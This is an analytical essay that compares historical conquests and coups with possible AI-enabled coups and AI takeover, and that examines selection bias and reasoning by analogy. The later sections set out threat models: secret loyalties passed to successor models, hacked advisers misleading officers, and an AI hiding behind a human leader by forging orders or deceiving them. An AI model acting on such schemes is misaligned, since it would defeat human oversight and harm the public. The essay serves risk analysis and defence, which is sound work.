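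The gap supports Singh, since many of the less successful plotters commanded troops directly. But insiders can sound out their colleagues in advance and drop a plan that finds no support. This may also explain the gap, because their weakest plans would never become attempts.

Orbach accepts Singh's general idea but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups Singh studied closely took place in Ghana, and his data begin in 1950. In February 1936, junior officers in Japan led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and assassinated political and military leaders. The army's leadership was divided until the emperor ordered it to put down the revolt. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, so no important officer could support them after that. In Turkey in 2016, plotters occupied a major television station and broadcast from it, but President Erdoğan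 addressed the nation through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases suggest that officers' expectations of one another depend partly on who they all think has the right to give orders.

### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced a dataset that many later studies build on in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. By this definition, 235 of the 475 attempts recorded from 1950 to 2017 succeeded (49.5 per cent). *Coups and regimes*, which uses a later version, counts 491 attempts since 1950 and also finds that about half succeeded. Other researchers define coups differently, and success rates range from 40 to 51 per cent across the six datasets that Albrecht and colleagues compare. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger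 in August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

An even chance does not mean that anyone who tries to overthrow a government has a 50 per cent chance. Attempts are rare, about one for every 25 years of a country's history, because plotters wait for a good opportunity. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. In the simplest version of this idea, G is what they gain by winning, L is what they lose by failing, and they act when their chance of success, p, satisfies:

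p > L / (G + L)

If failure would be as bad for plotters as success would be good, they wait for a 50 per cent chance of success. If failure would be only a third as bad, they act at 25 per cent, so there will be more attempts and a larger share will fail. Capozza concludes that the success rate reflects the risks plotters accept and can't be used to judge the strength of the governments they attack.

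Capozza also says that the success rate has barely changed as coups have become rarer. But Thyne and Powell, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myanmar coups are becoming more successful and more sophisticated* (2021), found that coups in the preceding decade or so had succeeded far more often than earlier ones.

### Petrograd in 1917 and Moscow in 1991

The Bolsheviks, a revolutionary socialist party led by Vladimir Lenin, took Petrograd, then Russia's capital, on 25 October 1917 (7 November in the modern calendar). They had won control of the Petrograd Soviet, an elected council of workers and soldiers, before then. The city's garrison had roughly 150,000 soldiers or more, many of whom feared that the Provisional Government would send them to the front. Most of the garrison either accepted the Soviet's authority or stayed neutral.

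Leon Trotsky, who organised the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd in 1917, later estimated that at most 25,000 to 30,000 people took an active part, in a city of more than two million. They occupied bridges, railway stations, the telephone exchange and the state bank with little fighting. About 3,000 military cadets, Cossacks and other troops were guarding the ministers in the Winter Palace, but most left during the day, and the assault that night killed few people.

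Under Powell and Thyne's definition, the Bolshevik takeover was closer to a revolution than a coup, because the Bolsheviks held no office in the government they overthrew. But they controlled a council that many soldiers were already willing to obey.

The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 started from a much stronger official position. Their committee of eight included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and, on 19 August, sent about 4,000 soldiers and 350 tanks into Moscow. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, who called for resistance from its parliament building. Tens of thousands of people gathered to protect him. A few tank crews changed sides, and officers in the KGB's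 special forces did not want to storm the building. The plotters cancelled the assault, and the troops withdrew on 21 August, by which time three civilians had died.

In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, the plotters had far more power than Yeltsin but lost the contest over information. Yeltsin's side spread false reports that soldiers were deserting in large numbers, and the plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey them. The refusals also mattered, because commanders who were reluctant to shoot civilians made the reports easier to believe, and the reports probably made other commanders more reluctant.

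### Taking power and keeping it

A group that has taken a capital still has to govern the country. In the election for a Constituent Assembly that began in November 1917, the Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote. They let the assembly meet for one day in January 1918 and then dissolved it. The civil war that followed lasted several years and killed millions of people, many through hunger and disease. To win it, the Bolsheviks built an army of about five million and relied on tens of thousands of officers who had served the tsar.

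Coup datasets cover little of this later stage. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for seven days, and Albrecht and colleagues require ten. By either standard, the Bolsheviks had succeeded before most of the civil war was fought.

Plotters who take a capital without a fight can also lose it. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, an official, chancellor. The elected government fled, but workers began a general strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to give him money. The soldiers could not do the work of the people who had stopped cooperating, and Kapp resigned after four days.

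### What changes if AI does the work

Plotters have therefore needed soldiers to help or stand aside, and then a workforce to keep the country running. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025, that advanced AI could remove both needs. They regard people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as one of history's crucial checks on power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly worries that autocrats with AI would no longer need people to carry out their orders.

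Davidson and his co-authors assume AI far more capable than today's, able to outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and to control robots that replace soldiers. They estimate that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if each needed no more computing power than a human brain. The copies could replace soldiers only if they had robots to control.

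*AI-enabled coups* identifies three developments that would make a coup easier.

**AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders.** An army might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. In a crisis, the robots might then follow an illegal order. Every robot running a copy of the same model would have this flaw, so the head of state would not have to win over one battalion after another. Robots built to obey would also coordinate more easily than human officers, who may wait to see which side is winning or worry about punishment. If AI researchers improved weapons very quickly, armies might rush to deploy robots for fear of falling behind a rival.

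**AI with secret loyalties.** The head of an AI company could order its internal AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to that person. Those systems could pass the loyalty on until some of their successors were working in the army. Every copy would inherit the hidden loyalty, so a few compromised systems could become a whole workforce. Faster research would shorten the time between generations, and fewer human employees would be there to notice. The copies could also coordinate without recruiting one another, because they would all act on the same person's order. Researchers have already trained models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. But Davidson and his co-authors say such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and inserting it takes a lot of technical work.

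**Exclusive access to strong AI.** By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers further, and a government could merge them into a single project. Access could also narrow inside each company, because fewer employees would need to use the strongest models once AI does the research. If AI greatly accelerated research, a company a few months ahead could have far more capable systems than anyone else. Its leaders could coordinate many copies of their AI on a secret project without hiring people who might expose it.

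METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which gives some support to the point about speed but doesn't show that one company has pulled far ahead of the rest.

These developments could reinforce one another. The head of a company with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could use them to insert loyalties that no outside auditor could find. A president with exclusive access could ask an AI adviser whether the army's robots would support a coup.

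Plotters could also use AI to mislead human soldiers. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, most officers consult the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that every copy tells its officer that the coup has broad support and is certain to succeed. This would work much like Singh's radio broadcast, except that each officer would hear the message privately from an adviser they trusted. The Turkish case suggests that officers may realise the adviser is wrong if they can still telephone one another or see the president speaking on a screen.

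### Whether an AI army would refuse

If developers trained an AI workforce to follow the law, all its copies might refuse an illegal order. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI this way and having several independent groups test it in a wide range of situations.

Training military robots to follow the law might not prevent a coup. During a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what the law requires, and a leader could use AI to write a persuasive legal justification. Training the robots always to defer to a court would let the judges stage a coup themselves. Today, the army would be unlikely to support a supreme court that claimed the powers of parliament and president without any basis.

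The Moscow coup shows how hard it could be for a law-abiding robot to judge who lawfully holds power. The plotters announced that Gorbachev was ill, so his duties had passed to the vice-president, as the constitution allowed. The robot would have had to find out whether he really was ill. Human officers faced the same question, but they reached different answers and had three days to watch events. If thousands of copies of the robot had accepted the false claim at once, Yeltsin might have found no hesitation among them to exploit.

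The behaviour of current AI models is only weak evidence that AI would refuse to help with a coup. The Hugging Face attack showed that how readily a model refuses depends heavily on its set-up, which a leader planning a coup would also try to choose. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends safeguards that don't depend on the AI's judgement, such as requiring several officials to approve orders to large groups of robots. It also suggests a human-controlled off-switch that works independently of the AI model.

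### Slow armies and rivals with AI

Armies may be slow to replace soldiers with autonomous weapons, because they are cautious about these weapons and would want to test them. Davidson and his co-authors accept this but expect competition between countries to speed up the change. They also argue that a coup would not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past.

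That comparison is less convincing than it looks, because a few battalions were enough when the rest of the army stood aside. Human soldiers might intervene if robots attacked their parliament, particularly if they expected to be replaced next. A partly automated army would therefore be safer than the comparison implies, as long as the human units kept enough weapons to resist and could agree that a coup was under way.

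Some routes to power don't require the army to adopt robots. A company that had automated its factories might secretly build its own weapons, though this would take robots far better than today's. An elected leader could also use AI to monitor opponents, prosecute them selectively and find gaps in the constitution, while replacing officials who object. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* also highlights gradual changes of this kind, which could happen sooner because they need mostly office work rather than robot soldiers.

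A small group would find it hard to take over if legislators, courts, opposition parties and competing companies had AI systems of similar quality. These rivals could use them to look for secret loyalties, protect military networks and warn officers about false reports. Davidson and his co-authors agree, but they worry that only a few people may have the strongest systems. They want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and developers to share most capabilities widely. They would keep the most dangerous military and hacking skills from the public, but let several branches of government oversee their use.

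Having several suppliers would help less if they all used the same AI to design their products. Their robots might then have the same security weaknesses, and one attack could disable or capture most of them.

Capozza's model is about human plotters, but it supports some worries about AI and weakens others. In the model, a group's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity, and extra members add nothing by themselves. A million copies that answer customers' questions would therefore matter less than a hundred that control a military network. But AI could make failure less dangerous for plotters by hiding who gave the orders, so they might attempt coups that are less likely to succeed.

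### When the AI seizes power for itself

Someone plotting a coup might use AI that only appears obedient. *AI-enabled coups* says it is quite possible that the coup would succeed at first and that the AI systems would then take power from the person who ordered it.

An AI that acted without a human plotter would have no recognised claimant to put forward. In Moscow, the vice-president could sign decrees as acting president, and the Bolsheviks could announce that power had passed to the soviets, which many soldiers respected. Officers have no established reason to obey an AI that declares itself head of state, and each would expect the others to ignore it, so it would struggle to become, in Singh's terms, the side that everyone expects to win. Foreign governments would be unlikely to recognise it.

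Fear would make the problem worse. Capozza argues that plotters can become so feared that nobody wants to join them. Suppose the officers in the earlier example expect to lose 9 under an AI government whatever they do. Joining or standing aside then no longer protects them if the AI wins, and they still lose nothing by resisting if the AI fails. Resisting becomes their best choice, however likely the AI is to succeed.

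An AI with these goals would therefore have good reason to hide behind a person. It could forge a president's orders or mislead a leader who trusted its advice, much as Cortés ruled for a time through Moctezuma. Officers would then be choosing between two human sides, as in past coups. But the AI would have to keep deceiving the person whose authority it was using, and that person could expose it.

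If an AI controlled enough robots, it would not need a human to claim power, because it would not need officers to believe in it or accept its authority. But until robots could also do the work that keeps a country running, a general strike like Germany's in 1920 might defeat it, if people knew an AI had taken power.

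## What historical cases can and cannot show about AI

A precedent can help show that something is possible, how often it happens, or what causes it, and each claim needs different evidence. One genuine case proves that something is possible. To work out how often it happens, we have to count the failures too, and to find the cause, we have to compare successes with failures that were otherwise alike. The famous conquests are strong evidence of what is possible, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens or why.

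In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo uses the historical cases mainly to refute what he calls "The China Argument". According to this argument, an AI would need to be vastly more capable than any person to take over the world, because China is much more capable than any single person and still can't do it. This is a version of the view that a takeover requires more power than the rest of the world combined.

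The same review criticises a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk. Carlsmith put the chance of takeover at 40 per cent for an AI that had already escaped, sought power and done at least a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Kokotajlo calls this "a mere 40%". Both accept that takeover is possible but disagree about how likely it is, and three successful conquests can't settle that.

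### Expeditions that came to nothing

Cortés and Pizarro are famous because they won. Choosing cases because they succeeded, which social scientists call selection on the outcome, hides how often similar attempts failed.

Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, led one of the failures. In mid-1527 he left Spain with five ships, 600 men and a grant to conquer the land north of the Gulf of Mexico. According to National Geographic's *He was shipwrecked in Texas in 1528*, many sailors deserted and a storm sank two ships off Cuba. Narváez reached Florida in the spring of 1528. He sent his remaining ships to look for a harbour and led about 300 men inland, because he had heard that the Apalachee people's country had food and gold.

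Narváez and his men found no rich cities. After months of illness and fighting, only 242 men were left, according to Central New Mexico Community College's *The Conquest of Tenochtitlàn*. They built five rafts, partly from the hides of their horses, and tried to sail to Mexico, but Narváez drowned. That November, 80 men were shipwrecked near Galveston, Texas, according to Texas A&M International University. Only four of them reached Mexico City, after years among the peoples of the region.

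At his talk on the conquests, Kokotajlo was asked about would-be conquerors who had failed. He guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If we count only Cortés and Pizarro, the success rate is 100 per cent. If we add the other parties, it falls to one of these figures:

2 / (2 + 6) = 25 per cent

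2 / (2 + 12) = 14 per cent

Kokotajlo doesn't think such failures undermine his case. Spaniards conquered both the Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest in the Americas. A party that never met an empire could not have tried to conquer one, so it is reasonable to leave that party out.

The relevant figure for AI depends on the question. To estimate how a conflict would end once a group of copies had money, servers and human allies, we should leave out the parties that starved in the wilderness. To estimate how likely a group of copies is to take over after escaping from its developer, we should include those parties, because many escaped groups might fail before they had money, servers and allies.

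Two successes in two attempts on empires are weak evidence of a high success rate, because both would succeed about one time in twenty even if each had only a 22 per cent chance. The record looks worse if we count smaller states. Francisco de Montejo twice failed to conquer the Maya of Yucatán before his son succeeded in the 1540s, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. In Asia, Chinese fleets drove off Portuguese ships near Guangzhou in 1521 and 1522. Research on coups is less skewed towards successes, because the main datasets include failed attempts.

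### Why successes alone can't reveal a cause

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) explains how choosing cases by their outcome can also mislead people about causes. Scholars had often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies grew unusually fast. All five governments tightly controlled workers, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

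Geddes rated developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression and compared the ratings with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression statistically accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth in East Asia but only 7 per cent across the developing world, where the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Earlier studies had left out slow-growing countries, whose governments had repressed workers just as often.

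The East Asian result was misleading because growth there was unusually high, averaging 5.2 per cent a year compared with 1 per cent in Africa. Choosing cases from that region was therefore much like choosing them for their success. Kokotajlo's cases have a similar problem, since all three come from Spain and Portugal in the early sixteenth century, when both countries were expanding exceptionally fast.

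Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to somewhat better technology combined with cunning that came from experience. The failures in Florida are a useful test of this explanation. Narváez had much the same weapons as Cortés. Hernando de Soto also had experience from the conquest of Peru, where he was one of Pizarro's captains. According to the Florida Center for Instructional Technology, he had read the survivors' story of Narváez's expedition before his own. De Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and died near the Mississippi three years later. His expedition conquered nothing, and about half his men made it back to Mexico.

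Neither commander found a ruler whose capture would have given him control of a large territory. Yucatán had no such ruler either, because its Maya were divided among many small states. These comparisons suggest that the conquerors of Mexico and Peru succeeded in large part because the empires they attacked had a single centre to seize and, in Mexico, many resentful subjects. Technology and experience may have been necessary, but they weren't enough.

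A set of successes can still show that a factor was unnecessary. Albuquerque won without help from an epidemic, so disease can't be essential to every conquest by a small force. Geddes accepts that a pattern found among successes may hold more widely, but argues that nobody can assume it does.

She discusses Theda Skocpol's study of revolutions, which has a better design. Skocpol examined the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and also cases where no revolution occurred. For example, Prussia and Japan faced foreign military threats at least as severe as France's, but their upper classes depended on the state and could not block its reforms, so the elite did not split. A similar study of conquest would compare Mexico with Yucatán and Peru with Florida.

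Scholars disagree about how far these statistical warnings apply to close historical study. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, observes that misunderstandings have at times hindered the debate. It also argues that researchers should worry about the bias even if they don't care whether their findings apply elsewhere. The concern therefore also covers anyone who draws lessons about AI from Cortés, since they are applying findings from one case to a very different one.

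### Cases that are not independent

Three conquests would be better evidence if they had happened independently. Pizarro, however, had interviewed Cortés and followed a similar plan, so his success was partly a repetition of an earlier one. The formula used earlier for copies that share errors gives a rough idea of the loss. If the correlation between the three cases were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would be worth:

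3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent cases

The dependence supports part of Kokotajlo's explanation, because it shows that conquerors learned from one another. But it makes the three cases weaker evidence about what small groups can do in general. All three also relied on the same kinds of ships and weapons, and on opponents who had little experience of Europeans.

A case from another period would add more evidence. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal after the commander of the ruler's army agreed to change sides. Division among the defenders was again crucial, even though this happened more than two centuries after Cortés and involved a different European country. But because Plassey is also a famous success, it doesn't show how often such plots failed.

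### What the winners wrote down

Most of what we know about the conquests comes from people with a stake in how they were seen. Cortés had sailed without permission and wrote long letters to his king to justify what he had done, so he had reason to present lucky escapes as clever plans. An argument based on his cunning therefore relies partly on his own account of it.

Exaggerated army sizes matter for the comparison with AI because it is striking mainly for how outnumbered the conquerors were. If an army of 80,000 was really 40,000, the conquest still shows that a small group can defeat a much larger one, but any estimate of how large an advantage the conquerors needed would be wrong.

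A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk suggested that an AI might need an advantage like that of a Greek demigod, citing a doubtful story that the Aztecs told the Spaniards they considered them gods. Another commenter traced the story to Francisco López de Gómara, who interviewed conquerors decades later, back in Spain, and whose work contains many other known errors. There is better evidence that the Aztecs spoke of the Spaniards as rightful rulers whose return they had long awaited. Cortés, one of his soldiers and a later work based on Aztec accounts all report this, but we can't tell whether the Aztecs meant it literally.

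Failures leave poorer records than successes. According to Macmillan's description of a book it published about the Narváez expedition, only two first-hand narratives survive, both European and flawed, and no oral tradition preserves the Native American side. We would know far less about what happened to the rest of the expedition without the four men who reached Mexico City. Some smaller parties may have vanished without leaving any account, which is one reason Kokotajlo could only guess at their number.

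### Predicting a third conqueror

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked convenient cases. On the morning he began his essay, he knew about Cortés and Pizarro but had never heard of Albuquerque. He predicted he would find similar stories from around the same time, searched online and found Albuquerque within 20 minutes. He argues that three such successful conquerors from one small region can't be a coincidence, especially since dozens of less successful ones followed.

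This is better than simply collecting examples, because the prediction could have failed. How much it proves depends on how likely it was to fail if Kokotajlo was wrong. Suppose that the Spaniards and Portuguese had no general advantage and that each of 20 expeditions had a 10 per cent chance of winning spectacularly by luck. The chance of at least one such victory would be:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 per cent

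A search for one more success would therefore probably have found one even if all the successes were due to luck. Kokotajlo also hadn't specified how similar the third case had to be, so Albuquerque still counted, although he took ports rather than an empire.

A harder test would fix the rules in advance. For example, a historian could list every European expedition of 100 to 2,000 men that attacked an organised state between 1500 and 1550, then predict what share succeeded. Kokotajlo's scored predictions about Mexico and Peru were closer to this standard, but they were about why Cortés and Pizarro won, so they couldn't show how often other expeditions failed.

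### How philosophers judge an analogy

Even a perfect record of past conquests would leave open whether it applies to AI. Philosophers of science have tried to work out when similarities between two things justify concluding that they are alike in some further way.

Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table with two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the new case. Some features are shared, some differ and some are unknown in the new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* illustrates this with an eighteenth-century argument by Thomas Reid. Reid thought that because other planets orbit the sun like the Earth, and several have moons and turn on an axis, it was not unreasonable to suppose that they had living creatures too. Hesse held that, within each column, the shared features should be causally connected to the one we want to predict.

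Counting similarities between two cases is not enough to justify an analogy. Being the same colour, among swans, follows the same logical rules as being the same length, among line segments, but if swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, that is no reason to conclude that equal line segments do. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, and so more like Antarctica, but cold makes life harder, and ancient Mars was probably more suitable for it.

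The Spanish conquerors won despite starting with a tiny share of a society's power. AI copies might also start with a tiny share, which makes the comparison striking, but this likeness gives us no reason to think that they would win.

The philosopher Paul Bartha requires two things of a good analogy. The features the two cases share must be clearly connected to the outcome in the familiar case, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it. For the conquests, this means explaining why the Spaniards won and then asking whether AI copies could win for the same reasons. The dispute about smallpox's role is therefore central to the comparison.

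An analogy that passes Bartha's test may show only that an idea deserves investigation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from showing that the idea has a particular probability. Kokotajlo's stated conclusion, that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people think, mostly needs only the first kind of support. Someone who used the conquests to argue for a 40 or 80 per cent chance of takeover would have to show that the analogy supports that probability.

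### Conquerors, plotters and copies

The table applies these ideas to six features. The middle column gives the part that each played in past conquests and coups.

| Feature | Role in past takeovers | AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Small numbers were a handicap, which groups overcame by recruiting | Differs: they can multiply by copying |
| Speed | Surprise helped, but nobody thought much faster than their opponents | Differs: they may think faster, but must still wait for people |
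| Common purpose | Groups quarrelled but stayed united when it mattered most | Unknown: it depends on training |
| Allies | Decisive in Mexico; in coups, most of the army had only to stand aside | Unknown: some people or governments might help |
| Legitimacy | A king's name or a high rank made others listen and obey | Differs: they would have to act through a person |
| Vulnerability to shutdown | No counterpart: opponents had to fight or arrest them | Differs: people can cut off their computers |

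None of these features is clearly shared. The strongest similarity is that the societies under attack are divided now, as they were then. Such divisions help explain why Cortés won, so this similarity comes closest to meeting Bartha's first requirement. It is unclear whether it meets the second, because rival groups might recognise AI copies as a common threat.

The difference in numbers is the hardest to assess, because no group in history could copy its members. Armies can train recruits from the same manual, and religious orders can teach the same doctrine for centuries, but every recruit has taken years to grow up and arrives with personal interests and loyalties. An AI that could copy itself would need computers rather than recruits, and each copy would already have all its skills.

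We can't use the historical record to work out how much copying helps. Copying might remove the need to recruit, which was the slowest and riskiest part of many past attempts, but shared weaknesses might make a group of copies more fragile than any past army.

People's ability to switch off servers makes takeover by AI look less likely than the conquests suggest, while AI's speed and ability to be copied make it look more likely. A poor analogy leaves us uncertain about AI, and that uncertainty is not evidence of safety.

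### How far a precedent should change an opinion

Simple arithmetic shows why a precedent can impress a sceptic but hardly affect anyone else. Suppose two people are considering whether AI copies that start with little power could ever take over a society. The sceptic puts the chance that this is possible at 10 per cent, and the other, who is already worried, puts it at 90 per cent. Both then learn about Cortés for the first time.

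Assume that history would contain a conquest like his with a probability of 90 per cent if AI takeover is possible, and 30 per cent if it is not. The second number is well above zero because people might be able to do something that AI copies can't. The news is therefore three times as likely if AI takeover is possible. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, says to multiply the odds by three:

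Sceptic: 1:9 becomes 3:9, or 25 per cent

Worried person: 9:1 becomes 27:1, or about 96 per cent

Learning about Cortés raises the sceptic's estimate by 15 percentage points, and the worried person's by only 6. Suppose both believe that, if takeover is possible, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will happen. The sceptic's forecast then rises from 1 to 2.5 per cent. The worried person's rises only from 9 to about 9.6 per cent, so the case gives them almost no new reason to expect a takeover.

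These numbers are invented, but the example also shows why independence matters. If the sceptic treated Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque as three independent pieces of evidence, they would multiply the odds by 27 and go from 10 to 75 per cent, even though Pizarro's success partly repeated that of Cortés.

Most adults have known about Cortés since school. According to Bayes' theorem, evidence that someone has already taken into account shouldn't change their opinion again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as one of several reasons analogies fit the theory badly. Another is that people often use analogies for new ideas that they haven't yet assigned a probability. Some philosophers therefore think analogies help people choose a starting probability, by showing that an idea is serious enough to test. Kokotajlo's essay probably did this for readers who had never connected the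 conquests with AI.

### Listing the differences too

Officials have long used historical comparisons to make quick decisions. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended writing down the similarities and differences before relying on any comparison. One of their cases was the American swine flu scare of 1976. Officials feared a repeat of the deadly 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Listing the differences might have led officials to plan for the possibility that the virus would not spread, even though they still could not have known whether it would.

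The method works only if people list the similarities and differences honestly. Someone using the comparison to win an argument will tend to stress the similarities, while a critic will stress the differences. For AI takeover, having a historian and an AI researcher draw up separate lists would help, because each is likely to notice differences the other misses.

Researchers have studied comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons more systematically than comparisons between AI and conquerors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works whose writers drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. These writers generally agree that both technologies could do enormous harm and give countries a strategic advantage. They also stress that software is much harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that countries don't agree on how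 dangerous AI is.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences. It provides concepts such as deterrence, and it widens the range of policies people will discuss, since governments in the 1940s seriously considered putting nuclear technology under international control. It also provides warnings. For instance, Soviet spies learned the Manhattan Project's secrets despite its strict security. One work concludes that an AI company shouldn't put off safety research until just before it builds a powerful system, because rivals would probably be close behind and leave it little time.

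Drawing lessons from a historical case requires less similarity to the present than basing a forecast on it. A policymaker can learn from a failed treaty even if the same treaty would fail for different reasons today. But a forecast that AI copies could repeat what Cortés did requires the same causes to be present today, so each important difference weakens it. Defenders can still take warnings from the conquests, such as the danger of letting a powerful newcomer become the only partner that all their rivals share.

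Hatz's review has its own selection problem because it excluded works that made no recommendations for AI. It would therefore mostly miss scholars who studied nuclear history and decided that it offered no lessons for AI. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the nuclear analogy, but it can't show how often the analogy leads to good policy. Hatz also reports warnings about relying on a single historical case and on biased records, which apply equally to the conquests.

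### The alternative is often a hidden analogy

People who leave history out of the discussion because of these faults often rely on another comparison without saying so. The China argument treats an AI as something like a country. Someone who says we could switch a dangerous AI off may be picturing a household appliance, and someone who expects it to obey may be picturing a tool or an employee. These comparisons also need testing, which is harder when nobody has stated them.

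Analogy may also be the only evidence available. Archaeologists in Peru found odd marks on the necks of ancient pots and could not ask the potters what they meant. Potters there today use similar marks to recognise their own work when they share a kiln, so the old marks probably had the same purpose. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, explains that two situations can share a system of relations even if the things in them look nothing alike. For example, an AI and a Spanish captain have little in common, but either might set one faction against another.

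AI researchers have an advantage over archaeologists because they can experiment on what they study. Benjamin Franklin had a similar advantage in 1749, when he listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and ability to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted electricity, so he thought it might attract lightning too, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Nobody could safely test a whole takeover, but developers can test parts of one, such as whether copies of a model can keep a shared secret under questioning or persuade strangers to take risks for them.
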